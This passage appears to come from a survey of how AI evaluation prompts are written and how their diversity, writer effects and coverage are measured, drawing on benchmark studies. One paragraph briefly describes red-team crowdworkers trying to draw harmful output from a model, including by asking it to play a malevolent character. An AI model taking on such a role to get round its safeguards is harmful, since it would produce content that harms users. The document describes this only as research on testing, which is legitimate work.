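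The method picked which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, it usually picked that candidate, doing so in 80% to 90% of cases for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were human stories and the other candidate was a model's, it picked the human story only 30.8% of the time, so human stories were usually closer to a model's version than to each other. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that models converge on an average plot that resembles many human stories but lacks their variety.

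The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the human stories come from two different people, while each model is compared with itself. One person who wrote two stories from the same prompt might repeat themselves too. Comparing different models avoids this problem. In the triplets judged by people, when the reference came from one model and the candidates from a second model and a person, the graders chose the second model's story 91.1% of the time. That figure comes from only 28 triplets, but the larger automatic comparison shows the same pattern.

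Asking for variety didn't help much when Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier model-written stories for a prompt and asked for one as different as possible. The results were still much more alike than the human stories. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had more success by listing what should change, such as tone, genre, point of view and theme. With these instructions, answers to the metaphor prompt covered between 1.6 and 3.5 times as much area on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, depending on the model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a one-line metaphor is much easier to vary than a plot. They suggest that a model can sometimes give more varied answers than it does under a plain prompt.

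Which differences matter depends on the task. Jain and colleagues note that a model should give the same answer every time it is asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, whereas two stories should differ in things like plot, genre or setting. People also find this hard to judge. They agreed 74% of the time on whether two answers to a creative prompt were meaningfully different, the lowest figure for any type of task in the study. They may find it easier to judge which of two stories is closer to a third, the question Thennal D K and Hatzel asked.

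Testers can also ask narrower questions. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) measures how evenly a group of stories from one prompt is spread across genres, styles and tones, and how often names recur. If seven stories out of ten have a heroine called Elara, each of the seven shares her name with six of the other nine. A tester can count names by hand, but someone still has to compare the plots, because the count won't show when ten differently named heroines all rescue a friend from a flood.

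### Where the premises come from

The prompts in this research come from few sources. *Art or Artifice?* is based on twelve stories published in the *New Yorker* between 2020 and 2023. GPT-4 summarised each plot in a sentence, people checked the summaries, and three models wrote a story from each summary. The writing is easier to compare because the human and model stories share a plot. But twelve plots from one magazine cover only a small part of fiction, and the human writers, unlike the models, chose their own plots.

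Tutone and colleagues, Thennal D K and Hatzel, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos all used prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Atmakuru and colleagues did the same for half of CS4. Any agreement between these studies may partly reflect their shared source. Filtering can narrow the range of prompts further. Thennal D K and Hatzel needed two stories of 200 to 300 words that had appeared within minutes of each other and received at least 100 upvotes each, which favours ideas that many people immediately wanted to write about.

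Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built SciFi-100, a set of science-fiction premises, in *LLM Review*. They listed ten aspects of creative writing, had GPT-4o generate 20 premises for each, then selected and revised ten per aspect by hand for variety and relevance. The selection could remove near-duplicates and weak ideas, but only a complete rewrite could add a kind of premise that GPT-4o had never suggested. GPT-4o also scored the finished stories and was one of the models tested. Nine students rated stories as a check, but only those that one small model produced using the paper's own method.

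Nearly all of these prompts also ask for very short pieces. The stories run to about 300 words in SciFi-100, 500 in CS4, and between 200 and 500 in the study by Tutone and colleagues. Even the *New Yorker* stories have at most 2,400 words. A 300-word story has little room for a rounded character and few chances for the plot to contradict itself. A tester who wants to know whether a model forgets in chapter nine what it established in chapter two has to request and read all nine chapters.

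## What goes wrong when a few people write most of the prompts

A set of prompts also depends on who writes it, because every writer has favourite topics, phrasings and tricks, and makes assumptions without noticing. For example, the test prompts about the intervals, the snail and the dragon all put the unusual condition at or near the end. A model that forgets conditions from the start of a long request could pass all three. A *writer effect* is a regularity like this that comes from the writer rather than the task. If writer effects are strong, a thousand prompts may reflect only a few people's ideas.

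Paying people by the task can strengthen their habits. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid most of their 324 crowdworkers a fixed sum for every five conversations in which they tried to make a model say something harmful. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term, changing only the target and the first letter of the insult.

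Shared instructions can lead a whole group of people to word their questions the same way. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 sets of questions written by crowdworkers, along with the instructions the workers had received. For each set, they found the most common pattern of words in the instructions' example questions. On average, 73% of the examples followed the pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions the workers wrote. In a set about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the test questions, while very few used alternatives such as "What is the duration of" or "For how much time".

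The 61% figure probably overstates the influence of the examples, because some of the patterns are as broad as "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", and many English questions start that way anyway. Parmar and colleagues provide better evidence from two of the sets, where the dominant pattern was much less common in questions collected without examples in the instructions than in those collected with them.

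### The effective number of writers

The number of contributors says little about how evenly they shared the work. A better measure is the *effective number of writers*. If writer $i$ wrote a share $s_i$ of the prompts, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Suppose ten people write 1,000 prompts. One writes 400, another writes 200, and the other eight write 50 each. The squared shares add up to

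$$0.4^2 + 0.2^2 + 8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22,$$

so the effective number of writers is 1/0.22, or about 4.5. If all ten had written 100 prompts each, it would be 10. The sum itself also has a simple meaning. If someone picks a prompt at random, puts it back and picks again, there is a 22% chance that both picks have the same writer. Prompts by one writer tend to resemble each other, which also makes the margin of error on a model's score wider than the number of prompts suggests.

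The number of writers is an imperfect measure of how varied their prompts are. Ten people who follow the same examples may produce less variety than three who don't, and one versatile writer may produce as much as several with a narrow range.

Contributors to open projects often do very unequal amounts of work. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the workers made about 80% of the 38,961 attempts, so the effective number of writers was at most 77. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce harmful pictures. Half of the 88 entrants submitted three or fewer prompts, while one submitted 566, about 37% of the total. Even if the other 87 had shared the rest equally, the effective number of writers would be seven.

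*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) gives the largest shares for three well-known datasets. OpenBookQA contains science questions, CommonsenseQA contains questions about everyday knowledge, and MNLI contains sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Set | Items | Writers | Top writer's share | Top five writers' share | Effective number of writers |
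|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% | 9 to 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17% | 70% | 8 to 10 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 10% | 22% | 31 to 67 |

The last column gives ranges because the top five writers' shares don't determine the exact value. CommonsenseQA has more writers than OpenBookQA but probably a lower effective number of writers, because five people wrote 70% of it.

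### Can a model learn a writer's habits?

Geva and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to test whether having a few people write most of a dataset affects scores. Researchers at the time usually trained such a model on most of a dataset and tested it on the rest. If the same people wrote both parts, a good score might partly reflect patterns the model had learned from those people's writing.

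The researchers first labeled each item to identify its writer, which improved the model's accuracy. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that increase could be due to chance.

BERT could often identify who wrote an example from its text alone. The researchers trained it to recognise the five most productive writers in each dataset and scored it from 0 to 1, with both missed and false identifications lowering the score. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the writers in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the top writer in OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for those in MNLI.

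In their main experiment, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on items by writers whose work was not in its training data. For each dataset, they chose five groups of five people who had each written only a few items. For each group, they trained BERT on everyone else's items, tested it on the group's, and compared the result with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. On CommonsenseQA, the differences ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and on MNLI from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5.

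The 23-point figure is unreliable because that group had written only about 44 questions and the result varied by about 8 points between runs. But a loss of at least 12 points in every group is unlikely to be due to chance.

These groups might also have written harder questions than other people. When the researchers held out one productive writer at a time, results on OpenBookQA ranged from a 13.5-point loss to an 8.2-point gain, so some writers' questions seem to have been easier than others'.

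To test whether a productive writer's items were hard or just unfamiliar to the model, the researchers moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of them into the training set, and removed other items to keep its size the same. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five top writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. This points to unfamiliarity, because seeing a few of the questions should make little difference if they were simply hard. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's more even distribution of work among writers and its much larger size may both have contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

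The experiment also doesn't reveal what BERT picked up. It could have been a writer's phrasing, choice of topics or way of inventing wrong answers.

Nobody seems to have published a full replication with a current large language model. The problem may well be smaller now, because people often test a model without first training it on questions by the test's writers. But it could return if a developer buys training prompts and test prompts from the same small pool of specialists. Even if a model has never seen a writer's work, its score covers only what the writer thought to ask.

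### Writers who take shortcuts

Some of the habits people bring to writing prompts save them effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowdworkers to write difficult multiple-choice questions about short passages, and collected 1,225 questions. The researchers recorded signs of shortcuts, such as working quickly, copying words from the passage, taking the answer from its first or last sentence, and listing the correct option first. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong.

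The instructions asked writers for questions that nobody could answer from the passage alone. A model that saw the passage and the four options, but not the question, still chose correctly 59.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models missing part of the input generally did best on questions by the writers who took the most shortcuts. Those questions were also less likely to be valid and more likely to need only simple word matching.

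Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on questions by the third of writers who took the most shortcuts, and tested the models on everyone else's questions. They did this for six kinds of shortcut and for a combined measure. Accuracy averaged 85.1%, compared with 87.5% after training on the same number of questions by randomly chosen writers. Part of this gap may arise because the test is harder without the shortcut-takers' questions.

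The paper says it confirms that models do worse on questions from unseen writers, but its figures don't show this. Accuracy averaged 87.5% both when the test questions came from writers absent from the training set and when the questions were split at random. One possible reason is that the researchers asked people to do no more than eight tasks of four questions each. If everyone complied, nobody wrote more than 2.6% of the set, and the effective number of writers was at least 38. The task and the models also differed from those in the 2019 study, so the limit may not be the explanation.

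Shortcuts didn't become more common as people wrote more questions, so tiredness is probably not the cause, at least for people who write up to 32 questions. Shortcuts also showed no link with passage length. Some people apparently take more shortcuts than others from the start, and a set of questions written mostly by a few such people will have the same flaw throughout.

### Who writes current test sets?

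It is often hard to find out who wrote a benchmark's prompts. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) reviewed the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks. People had written or labelled items for 29 of them, and 17 of those 29 papers gave no demographic information about these people. Half of the 30 papers didn't explain how the writers and labellers were chosen, and none reported their age, gender or ethnicity.

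Kraft and colleagues also found that 179 questions in CommonsenseQA contained "he", "man" or "his", while only 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The effective number of writers was about ten at most, so a few people's defaults could easily produce such a gap. But the researchers couldn't test whether the writers' backgrounds explain the biases, because the benchmark papers report too little about the writers.

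Several recent projects do describe their contributors. *LabOPBench* (2026), which tests decisions in laboratory work, had 22, all with at least three years of laboratory experience. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 long tasks from professions such as consulting, banking and law, had 256. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had 49 experts from 12 industries help write its grading criteria, with at least two people for each domain. Even with 49 experts in total, a domain with only two may depend heavily on their assumptions, so it is worth calculating the effective number of writers separately for each part of a set.

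*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,141 mathematics questions from 105 contributors. About 48% of the contributors were faculty members, 23% were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and 25% were undergraduates. Because these are percentages of people, they don't show how evenly the contributors shared the work. The collection has 269 questions on number theory but only one each on statistics and mathematical logic. This imbalance may reflect the contributors' interests, but the rules probably mattered too, since each question needed a definite final answer and couldn't include a diagram.

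The project paid between $36 and $3,623 for each accepted question, depending on difficulty. In interviews, contributors said that a question for the hardest part of the collection often took a day or more to write, while questions for the easier part took much less time. The project also limited each person's earnings to $20,000, which allowed 555 questions at the lowest rate but only five at the highest. A limit on earnings therefore does little to stop one person from writing a large share of the easy questions.

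### The case for a small group of experts

Some prompts need knowledge that few people have, and recruiting many more crowdworkers may not produce them. One question in the hardest part of Soohak asks how simple a certain four-dimensional space can be if it has to contain a given three-dimensional one. Its author thought solving it would probably require extending a known proof in a way nobody had published.

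*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an expert usually can't write a benchmark alone. A test of how well models extract information from Mexican health records, for example, needs a clinician who knows the right answers, an engineer who can turn them into a scoring program, a statistician who can choose a representative sample, and a developer who can make it all run reliably. Very few people have all four skills. Daniel and colleagues want to remove this barrier with tools that would let clinicians and other experts write tests directly. The paper offers no measurements, but its argument helps explain why the same few people write so many benchmarks.

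A small group can also find weaknesses that a large crowd misses. The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested had learned partly from Python code, but none of the attempts by their crowd of 324 people involved writing code. The researchers had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and they acknowledge that mentioning code might have helped. In their own informal testing, they also found a successful approach that the crowd hadn't tried, which was to ask the model to play a malevolent character.

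Bowman recommends hiring careful workers, checking their examples thoroughly and accepting a smaller test set. Earlier benchmarks had to be large partly because they also supplied training data, which models that have already learned from huge amounts of text no longer need. Bowman would use both well-trained non-experts from varied backgrounds, who bring more varied language, and experts, who help each question test the intended skill. This is a good argument for skilled writers and thorough checking, but it doesn't require the group to be small.

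Experts also make mistakes that their colleagues can catch. For *APEX-Agents*, experts attempted 96 of the 480 tasks from scratch, working only on tasks they had neither written nor reviewed. 10% of these tasks turned out to have a minor problem with the prompt, the grading criteria or the accompanying information. Checks like this improve accuracy but don't add variety, because a checker can approve every question without noticing that a whole topic, such as statistics, is missing.

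How much it matters that only a few people write the prompts depends on the purpose of the test. Five specialists may be enough to show that a model fails at some kind of proof. If a company wants to know how well the model handles mathematics in general, it needs people who would think of different problems. Almost anyone can write a prompt for a story about a dragon who is afraid of flying, so there is little reason to rely on five people for prompts like that.

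### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to limit each writer's share. If the project with ten writers keeps at most 100 prompts from each, it loses 400 of its 1,000 prompts, but the effective number of writers rises from 4.5 to 9. Similarly, when Quaye and colleagues analysed their contest, they kept a random 147 of the top contributor's 566 entries, which cut that person's share from about 37% to 13%. They repeated the analysis with ten different samples so that the result wouldn't depend on one draw.

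It is much less clear whether such limits make a test more informative. Malaviya and colleagues got encouraging results, but they didn't collect a second set without a limit for comparison. A limit also has a drawback if the top contributor is the best one. Someone who would have explored ten new topics has to stop, and the project may replace them with people who take shortcuts.

Using separate writers for the training and test sets is the remedy with the strongest evidence. Geva and colleagues recommend it, and their OpenBookQA results show that a random split can hide a large loss of accuracy on new writers' questions. This remedy makes the score more accurate but doesn't make the prompts more varied. It also makes no difference for a model that never trains on the writers' other work.

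Removing the examples from the instructions also made writers' questions less uniform, but many projects need examples to explain the task. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool of varied questions, which seems sensible, but they didn't test it. Simply adding more examples may not help. In five of the 14 sets, workers used the dominant pattern more often than the examples did, and several of those sets had relatively long lists of examples.

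Wider recruitment probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. Of the three datasets Geva and colleagues studied, MNLI had the most writers and the weakest writer effects, but it was also by far the largest. Recruiting more people doesn't guarantee that the work will be spread evenly. Quaye and colleagues advertised their contest on social media and a popular data-science site and held six hackathons, and one person still submitted over a third of the entries. They also multiplied each contestant's score by a measure of how varied their prompts were, but they ran no contest without this bonus for comparison, so its effect is unknown.

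Some projects review their prompts for diversity. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers with backgrounds in novels, education and copywriting to create everyday dialogues, such as a customer choosing a phone or a student choosing a degree subject. User-experience specialists judged the variety of each writer's work in a paid trial, and proofreaders and another professional writer checked the finished dialogues for variety. All the writers worked in English, which the researchers admit may have made their backgrounds more alike. They "hope" that the reviews reduced any effect of this, but they don't measure whether the reviews made the dialogues more varied.

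Reviewers can also tell writers what is missing while the writing is under way. For *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of how well models search for financial information, more than 50 finance professionals wrote questions to fit a plan of topics. The organisers kept comparing the questions with the plan, had writers fill the gaps, and revised or removed questions on topics that already had too many. This should prevent a set with 269 questions on one topic and one on another. But these checks can't correct an omission in the plan, and two writers could still fill every gap with their favourite trick.

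Most of these remedies are easier to test if each prompt has an anonymous label for its writer. Malaviya and colleagues recommend publishing such labels with the data. Anyone could then calculate the effective number of writers, leave out one writer's prompts at a time, and see whether the ranking of the models changes.

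## Measuring what a set of prompts covers and what it misses

A project can recruit many writers, limit each one's share of the prompts, and still have no prompts on an important topic. To find such gaps, it has to measure *coverage*, the share of relevant tasks, conditions or failure types that its prompts include. This figure depends on what the project counts as relevant, so it means little unless the project defines that set.

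Suppose a coding assistant receives ten kinds of request. Bug fixes make up 91% of the traffic, and the other nine kinds make up 1% each. A test set with prompts for only the nine rare kinds covers 90% of the kinds but only 9% of the requests. A set of only bug fixes covers 10% of the kinds and 91% of the requests. The first set is better for finding unusual failures, and the second gives a better idea of how often users will see a failure.

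Testers use several measures, and each has its own blind spot:

| Measure | What it needs | What it reports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array | A list of factors and their levels | Whether every pair of levels appears together | Failures that need three or more levels, and factors nobody listed |
| Concept coverage | Access to a model's internal activity | How strongly the prompts activate each concept | Concepts the model never learned |
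| Comparison with real use | A sample of real requests | Differences in topic, purpose and form | Rare requests, and people outside the sample |
| Search by intended use | A description of the use | How many of the prompts it finds are relevant | Uses nobody searches for |
| Spread of difficulty | Results from many models | Crowding and gaps on a scale of difficulty | Differences between equally hard prompts |
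| Good-Turing estimate | Observed failures, sorted by type | The chance that the next failure is of a new type | Anything outside the process that produced the failures |

### Covering arrays

The unusual condition comes late in the interval, snail and dragon prompts. A writer who notices this can vary its position and other factors, such as the length of the request, the type of task, the number of demands and the tone. Five factors with four levels each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, which is usually too many to write and check.

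A *covering array* is a smaller selection that includes every pair of levels at least once. Here is one for three factors with two levels each:

| Prompt | Position of the condition | Length of the request | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | Short | Familiar |
| 2 | Start | Long | Unfamiliar |
| 3 | End | Short | Unfamiliar |
| 4 | End | Long | Familiar |

Any two of the three factors show all four possible pairs of levels, so these four prompts cover every pair that the full set of eight would. The saving grows quickly with more factors and levels. Five factors with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen prompts cover every pair. Sixteen is the minimum because any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, and each prompt can contain only one of them.

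The four prompts in the table don't include a long, familiar problem with the condition at the start. A model that fails to apply the condition only when these three levels occur together would pass every test. The 16-prompt array has the same weakness, since it contains only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three levels. A failure on one of its prompts also doesn't reveal the cause, because each prompt contains ten pairs of levels. The writer still has to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

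Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much a covering array can miss. They tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of a picture change with a question change. They ran all of these on 1,500 questions, so they could see which failures a smaller selection of tests would have missed.

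Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" to one question when the picture was slightly blurred, and also when a few characters in the question were swapped for similar-looking ones. With both changes, it answered "Brown". Two Qwen models each answered many questions correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. Each model then got between 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the answers under combined changes were wrong, so each affected question was answered wrongly under fewer than ten combinations on average.

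A covering array of 25 combinations found 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68% with the same number of tests, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The array probably did worse because many of its tests use mild changes. A covering array makes more sense when the tester doesn't know which levels are hard. When Wan and Wang reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so chance doesn't explain most of them. The percentages could be quite different for tasks that involve only text.

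### Concepts inside the model

A grid contains only the factors its author thought of. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its list of concepts from inside a language model, using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given text. Each number tends to respond to one recognisable concept, and an automatic method labels it. The list for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has more than 45,000 concepts.

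Let $a_{c,i}$ be the average activation of concept $c$ over the words and word fragments of prompt $i$, and let $K$ be the number of concepts. The coverage of concept $c$ in benchmark $b$ is

$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} a_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'}\sum_{i \in b} a_{c',i}}.$$

The numerator is the concept's total activation over all the prompts, and the denominator is the average of that total across all concepts. If there were only four concepts, with totals of 6, 1, 1 and 0, the average would be 2 and the scores would be 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The scores always average 1, so they show how a benchmark is balanced across concepts, not how large it is. Copying every prompt ten times doesn't change the scores, while adding prompts about football lowers the score of most other concepts. To assess a group of benchmarks, the researchers average each concept's scores and count the concept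 as missing if the average is practically zero.

An analysis of ten popular benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, factual accuracy and social bias found that discussions of English football, especially the Manchester teams, were among the most heavily covered concepts. About 1% of the concepts (314) were missing, including "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".

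The second of these matters for problems with a missing premise, where asking for the information is one of the right responses. But the formula uses only the prompt, not the reply, so a concept that describes something an assistant does may register only weakly on a prompt that calls for it. The gap could therefore be smaller than it looks.

A result for SWE-bench is easier to verify. The method ranked compilation and computer security among the concepts that SWE-bench covers least, and none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. All but one of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30% of the concepts, but many of these gaps don't matter. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover most of the concepts. Bohacek and colleagues therefore had another model pick out the missing concepts that seemed relevant to each benchmark.

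The method can't detect a concept that the model never learned, because no number on the list represents it. This limits its use for finding what a model doesn't know. The list also depends on the autoencoder. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an autoencoder from a different model, they found similar themes but not the same individual concepts.

### Comparing prompts with what users ask

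If the prompts are meant to represent users' requests, the most direct check is to compare them with a sample of those requests. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, did this for ClimaQA, a benchmark of graduate-level climate questions that models wrote from textbooks. They collected 6,070 climate questions that people had asked chat assistants, then used a model to label both sets by topic, purpose and the kind of answer needed.

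Questions about atmospheric science made up a share of the benchmark about 63 percentage points higher than their share of users' questions. Users often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covers. About 60% of the benchmark's questions ask for a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among users' questions, which more often sought advice or help with writing. Users also tended to want paragraphs and lists, while most benchmark questions call for a value, a short statement or a choice between options. The differences in purpose and form remained when Liu and colleagues compared only the questions about atmospheric science.

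The users' questions came from three collections with nearly the same mix of topics, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual source. Still, most of the questions were in English, and people who let researchers see their conversations may not be typical. ClimaQA may cover graduate climate science well, but the mismatch matters if someone treats a ClimaQA score as a measure of how well a model answers the public's questions.

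Such a mismatch can easily arise because a factual question has an answer key and a request for advice usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues suggest drawing material from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose mix of topics closely resembles that of the users' questions. This would improve the coverage of topics, but someone would still have to turn the reports into requests for advice or writing and decide how to grade the answers.

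Prompts can also cover the right topics in the wrong words. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which finds relevant articles and has a language model answer from them. The system can also use a language model to expand a query before searching, but this is slow. To find out how often expansion helps, they tested 1,000 real queries and three sets of 1,000 queries that models had written from the encyclopedia's articles.

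Real users typed short phrases such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), and the ordinary search found something for 72.2% of their queries. The models' queries were longer and used a broader vocabulary that matched the articles less well. Hussain and Nielbo report that over 90% of the models' queries appeared to need expansion, compared with 27.8% of real queries.

That contrast is probably too strong, because the two figures don't seem to use the same definition. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the ordinary search found nothing. On one of the synthetic sets, the best expansion method found something for about 94% of queries, 32.9 points more than the ordinary search, so the ordinary search must have failed on about 40%, not 90%. It is fairer to compare the gain from that method, which was 32.9 points on this synthetic set and 14.2 points on real queries. The synthetic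 queries still more than doubled the apparent benefit of a resource-intensive step. The study covers only one Danish reference work, and the difference could be smaller where users write full questions.

### Searching benchmarks for a particular use

A developer who has no users yet may still want to know whether existing benchmarks cover an intended use. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this purpose. The developer describes the use in a sentence, and a language model writes three example questions for it. The tool compares the questions' embeddings with those of about 70,000 benchmark prompts and retrieves the closest prompts. A model then removes any that are clearly off topic.

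The researchers then changed one detail of a description at a time. For writing a function in Python, a model judged 86.7% of the retrieved prompts relevant, compared with 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. For stories, the share judged relevant ranged from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction. Someone who chooses a model for a Go project by its coding scores may therefore be relying almost entirely on its performance in other languages.

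These percentages describe only the prompts the tool retrieved. If a search returns 20 prompts, a language with 20 relevant prompts and a language with 2,000 can both reach 100%, so the real imbalance may be larger. A low percentage might also mean that the search missed relevant prompts, although a simpler keyword search showed the same pattern.

Relevance is partly a matter of opinion. Diddee and colleagues had ten specialists in language processing rate how relevant prompts were to various uses, and agreement between them was 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance. A prompt can also match the topic but test a different skill. A search for questions about Hinduism returned a prompt where the model has to give the most plausible continuation of a how-to article on learning about the religion. Some models that did best on a multiple-choice test of knowledge of Hinduism were close to the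 bottom on continuations of this kind. The tool finds prompts quickly, but the developer still has to read them to judge whether they are relevant.

### Coverage of easy and hard problems

A benchmark might include every relevant topic but ask only easy questions about each. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat a benchmark as a set of points on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). They don't use the share of models that fail a question as its difficulty, because that depends on which models took the test. They estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together, using a method from educational testing. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, the model's chance of answering correctly is

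$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and the chance rises with ability. The researchers rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, then calculate the *mismatch*, which is the average distance the questions would have to move to match a chosen distribution, and the *maximum gap*, which is the longest stretch of the scale without a question. For questions at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, the maximum gap is 0.8. Spreading them evenly would move the second question to 0.33 and the third to 0.67, so the mismatch with an even spread is (0.23 + 0.47)/4, or about 0.18.

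Of the 25 benchmarks analysed, ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 with an even spread, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. The 30 problems from AIME 2024 left a gap of 0.179, and their five largest gaps made up half of the scale. Small sets are bound to have gaps, but HumanEval's 164 problems still left one of 0.165.

An even spread is a neutral choice when nobody knows which difficulties matter, and Sun and colleagues prove a result to that effect. But users' requests are unlikely to be spread evenly, so a developer who has real traffic should compare the benchmark with that traffic rather than with an even spread.

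Gaps in difficulty may matter less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues show that if a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside a gap, its score may not change. But their formula for estimating difficulty represents each model's ability as a single number, and raising that number improves the chance of success at every difficulty. An improvement confined to a narrow range of difficulty would contradict the formula. Such an improvement could happen in practice, but the paper doesn't show how often it does.

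The BenchFill method fills a gap in a benchmark's range of difficulty by having a model rewrite existing questions until one has about the right difficulty. Experts then check the result. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. This improves the spread of difficulty but not necessarily the range of topics. For example, a hundred versions of the snail puzzle, with deeper wells and more exceptions, could be spread perfectly from easy to hard and still cover only one topic.

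### Mixing prompts from different sources

Real requests show what people want but rarely include the edge cases that experts worry about, while experts may write more polished prompts than ordinary users do. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the company Forum AI, describe a test of how models handle news and politics that combines three sources:

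- **Real prompts** come from forums and social media, with little editing.
- **Expert prompts** cover situations that are rare in the real ones, such as attempts to draw out a particular bias.
- **Synthetic prompts** fill the remaining gaps. They also supply matched versions of a question from different political positions.

The company labels every prompt by policy area, type of task and complexity. Nine areas, four types and five levels of complexity make 180 combinations, although 45 prompts could include every pair of labels from different categories. The company aims to keep about 65% of the prompts from one round of testing to the next so that it can compare results over time, and it replaces the rest as the news changes.

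The plan is sensible, but little evidence supports it. Goldfarb and colleagues test how well their graders agree, but they don't test whether the mixture finds more failures than a single source would. They also keep the prompts secret so that developers can't train for them, so outsiders can't check the coverage.

A set that mixes real and expert prompts also needs a separate score for each type. If a model fails 2% of the real prompts and 30% of the expert ones, the overall failure rate depends mainly on how many of each the company included. Labelling each prompt with its source lets the company report both rates.

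### Estimating what nobody has found yet

The measures so far compare prompts with an existing list or sample. The *Good-Turing estimate* instead uses the failures a tester has found to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type.

Suppose a tester sorts 200 failures into types and finds that 12 of the types occurred only once. If one of the 200 failures is picked at random, there is a 12/200, or 6%, chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 199. The next failure should compare to the 200 in nearly the same way, so the chance that it will be of a new type is also about 6%.

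The mathematics confirms this. Let $p_k$ be the share of all failures that are of type $k$. In $n$ independent failures, type $k$ occurs exactly once with probability $n p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of types that occur once, then

$$E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}.$$

The next failure can be the first of type $k$ only if the previous $n$ were all of other types, so the average chance of a new type is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$. The two expressions differ only in the exponent, which makes the estimate very slightly too high on average.

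The estimated chance of finding a new bug can be too low in a particular case. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulations. Because the estimate is an upper bound only on average, a cautious tester should add a margin.

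The 6% applies to failures, not to all requests, so if the model fails 2% of requests, only about 0.12% of requests will produce a failure of a new type. It also doesn't mean that the tester has found 94% of the types, because the 6% could come from a dozen undiscovered types or from hundreds of very rare ones.

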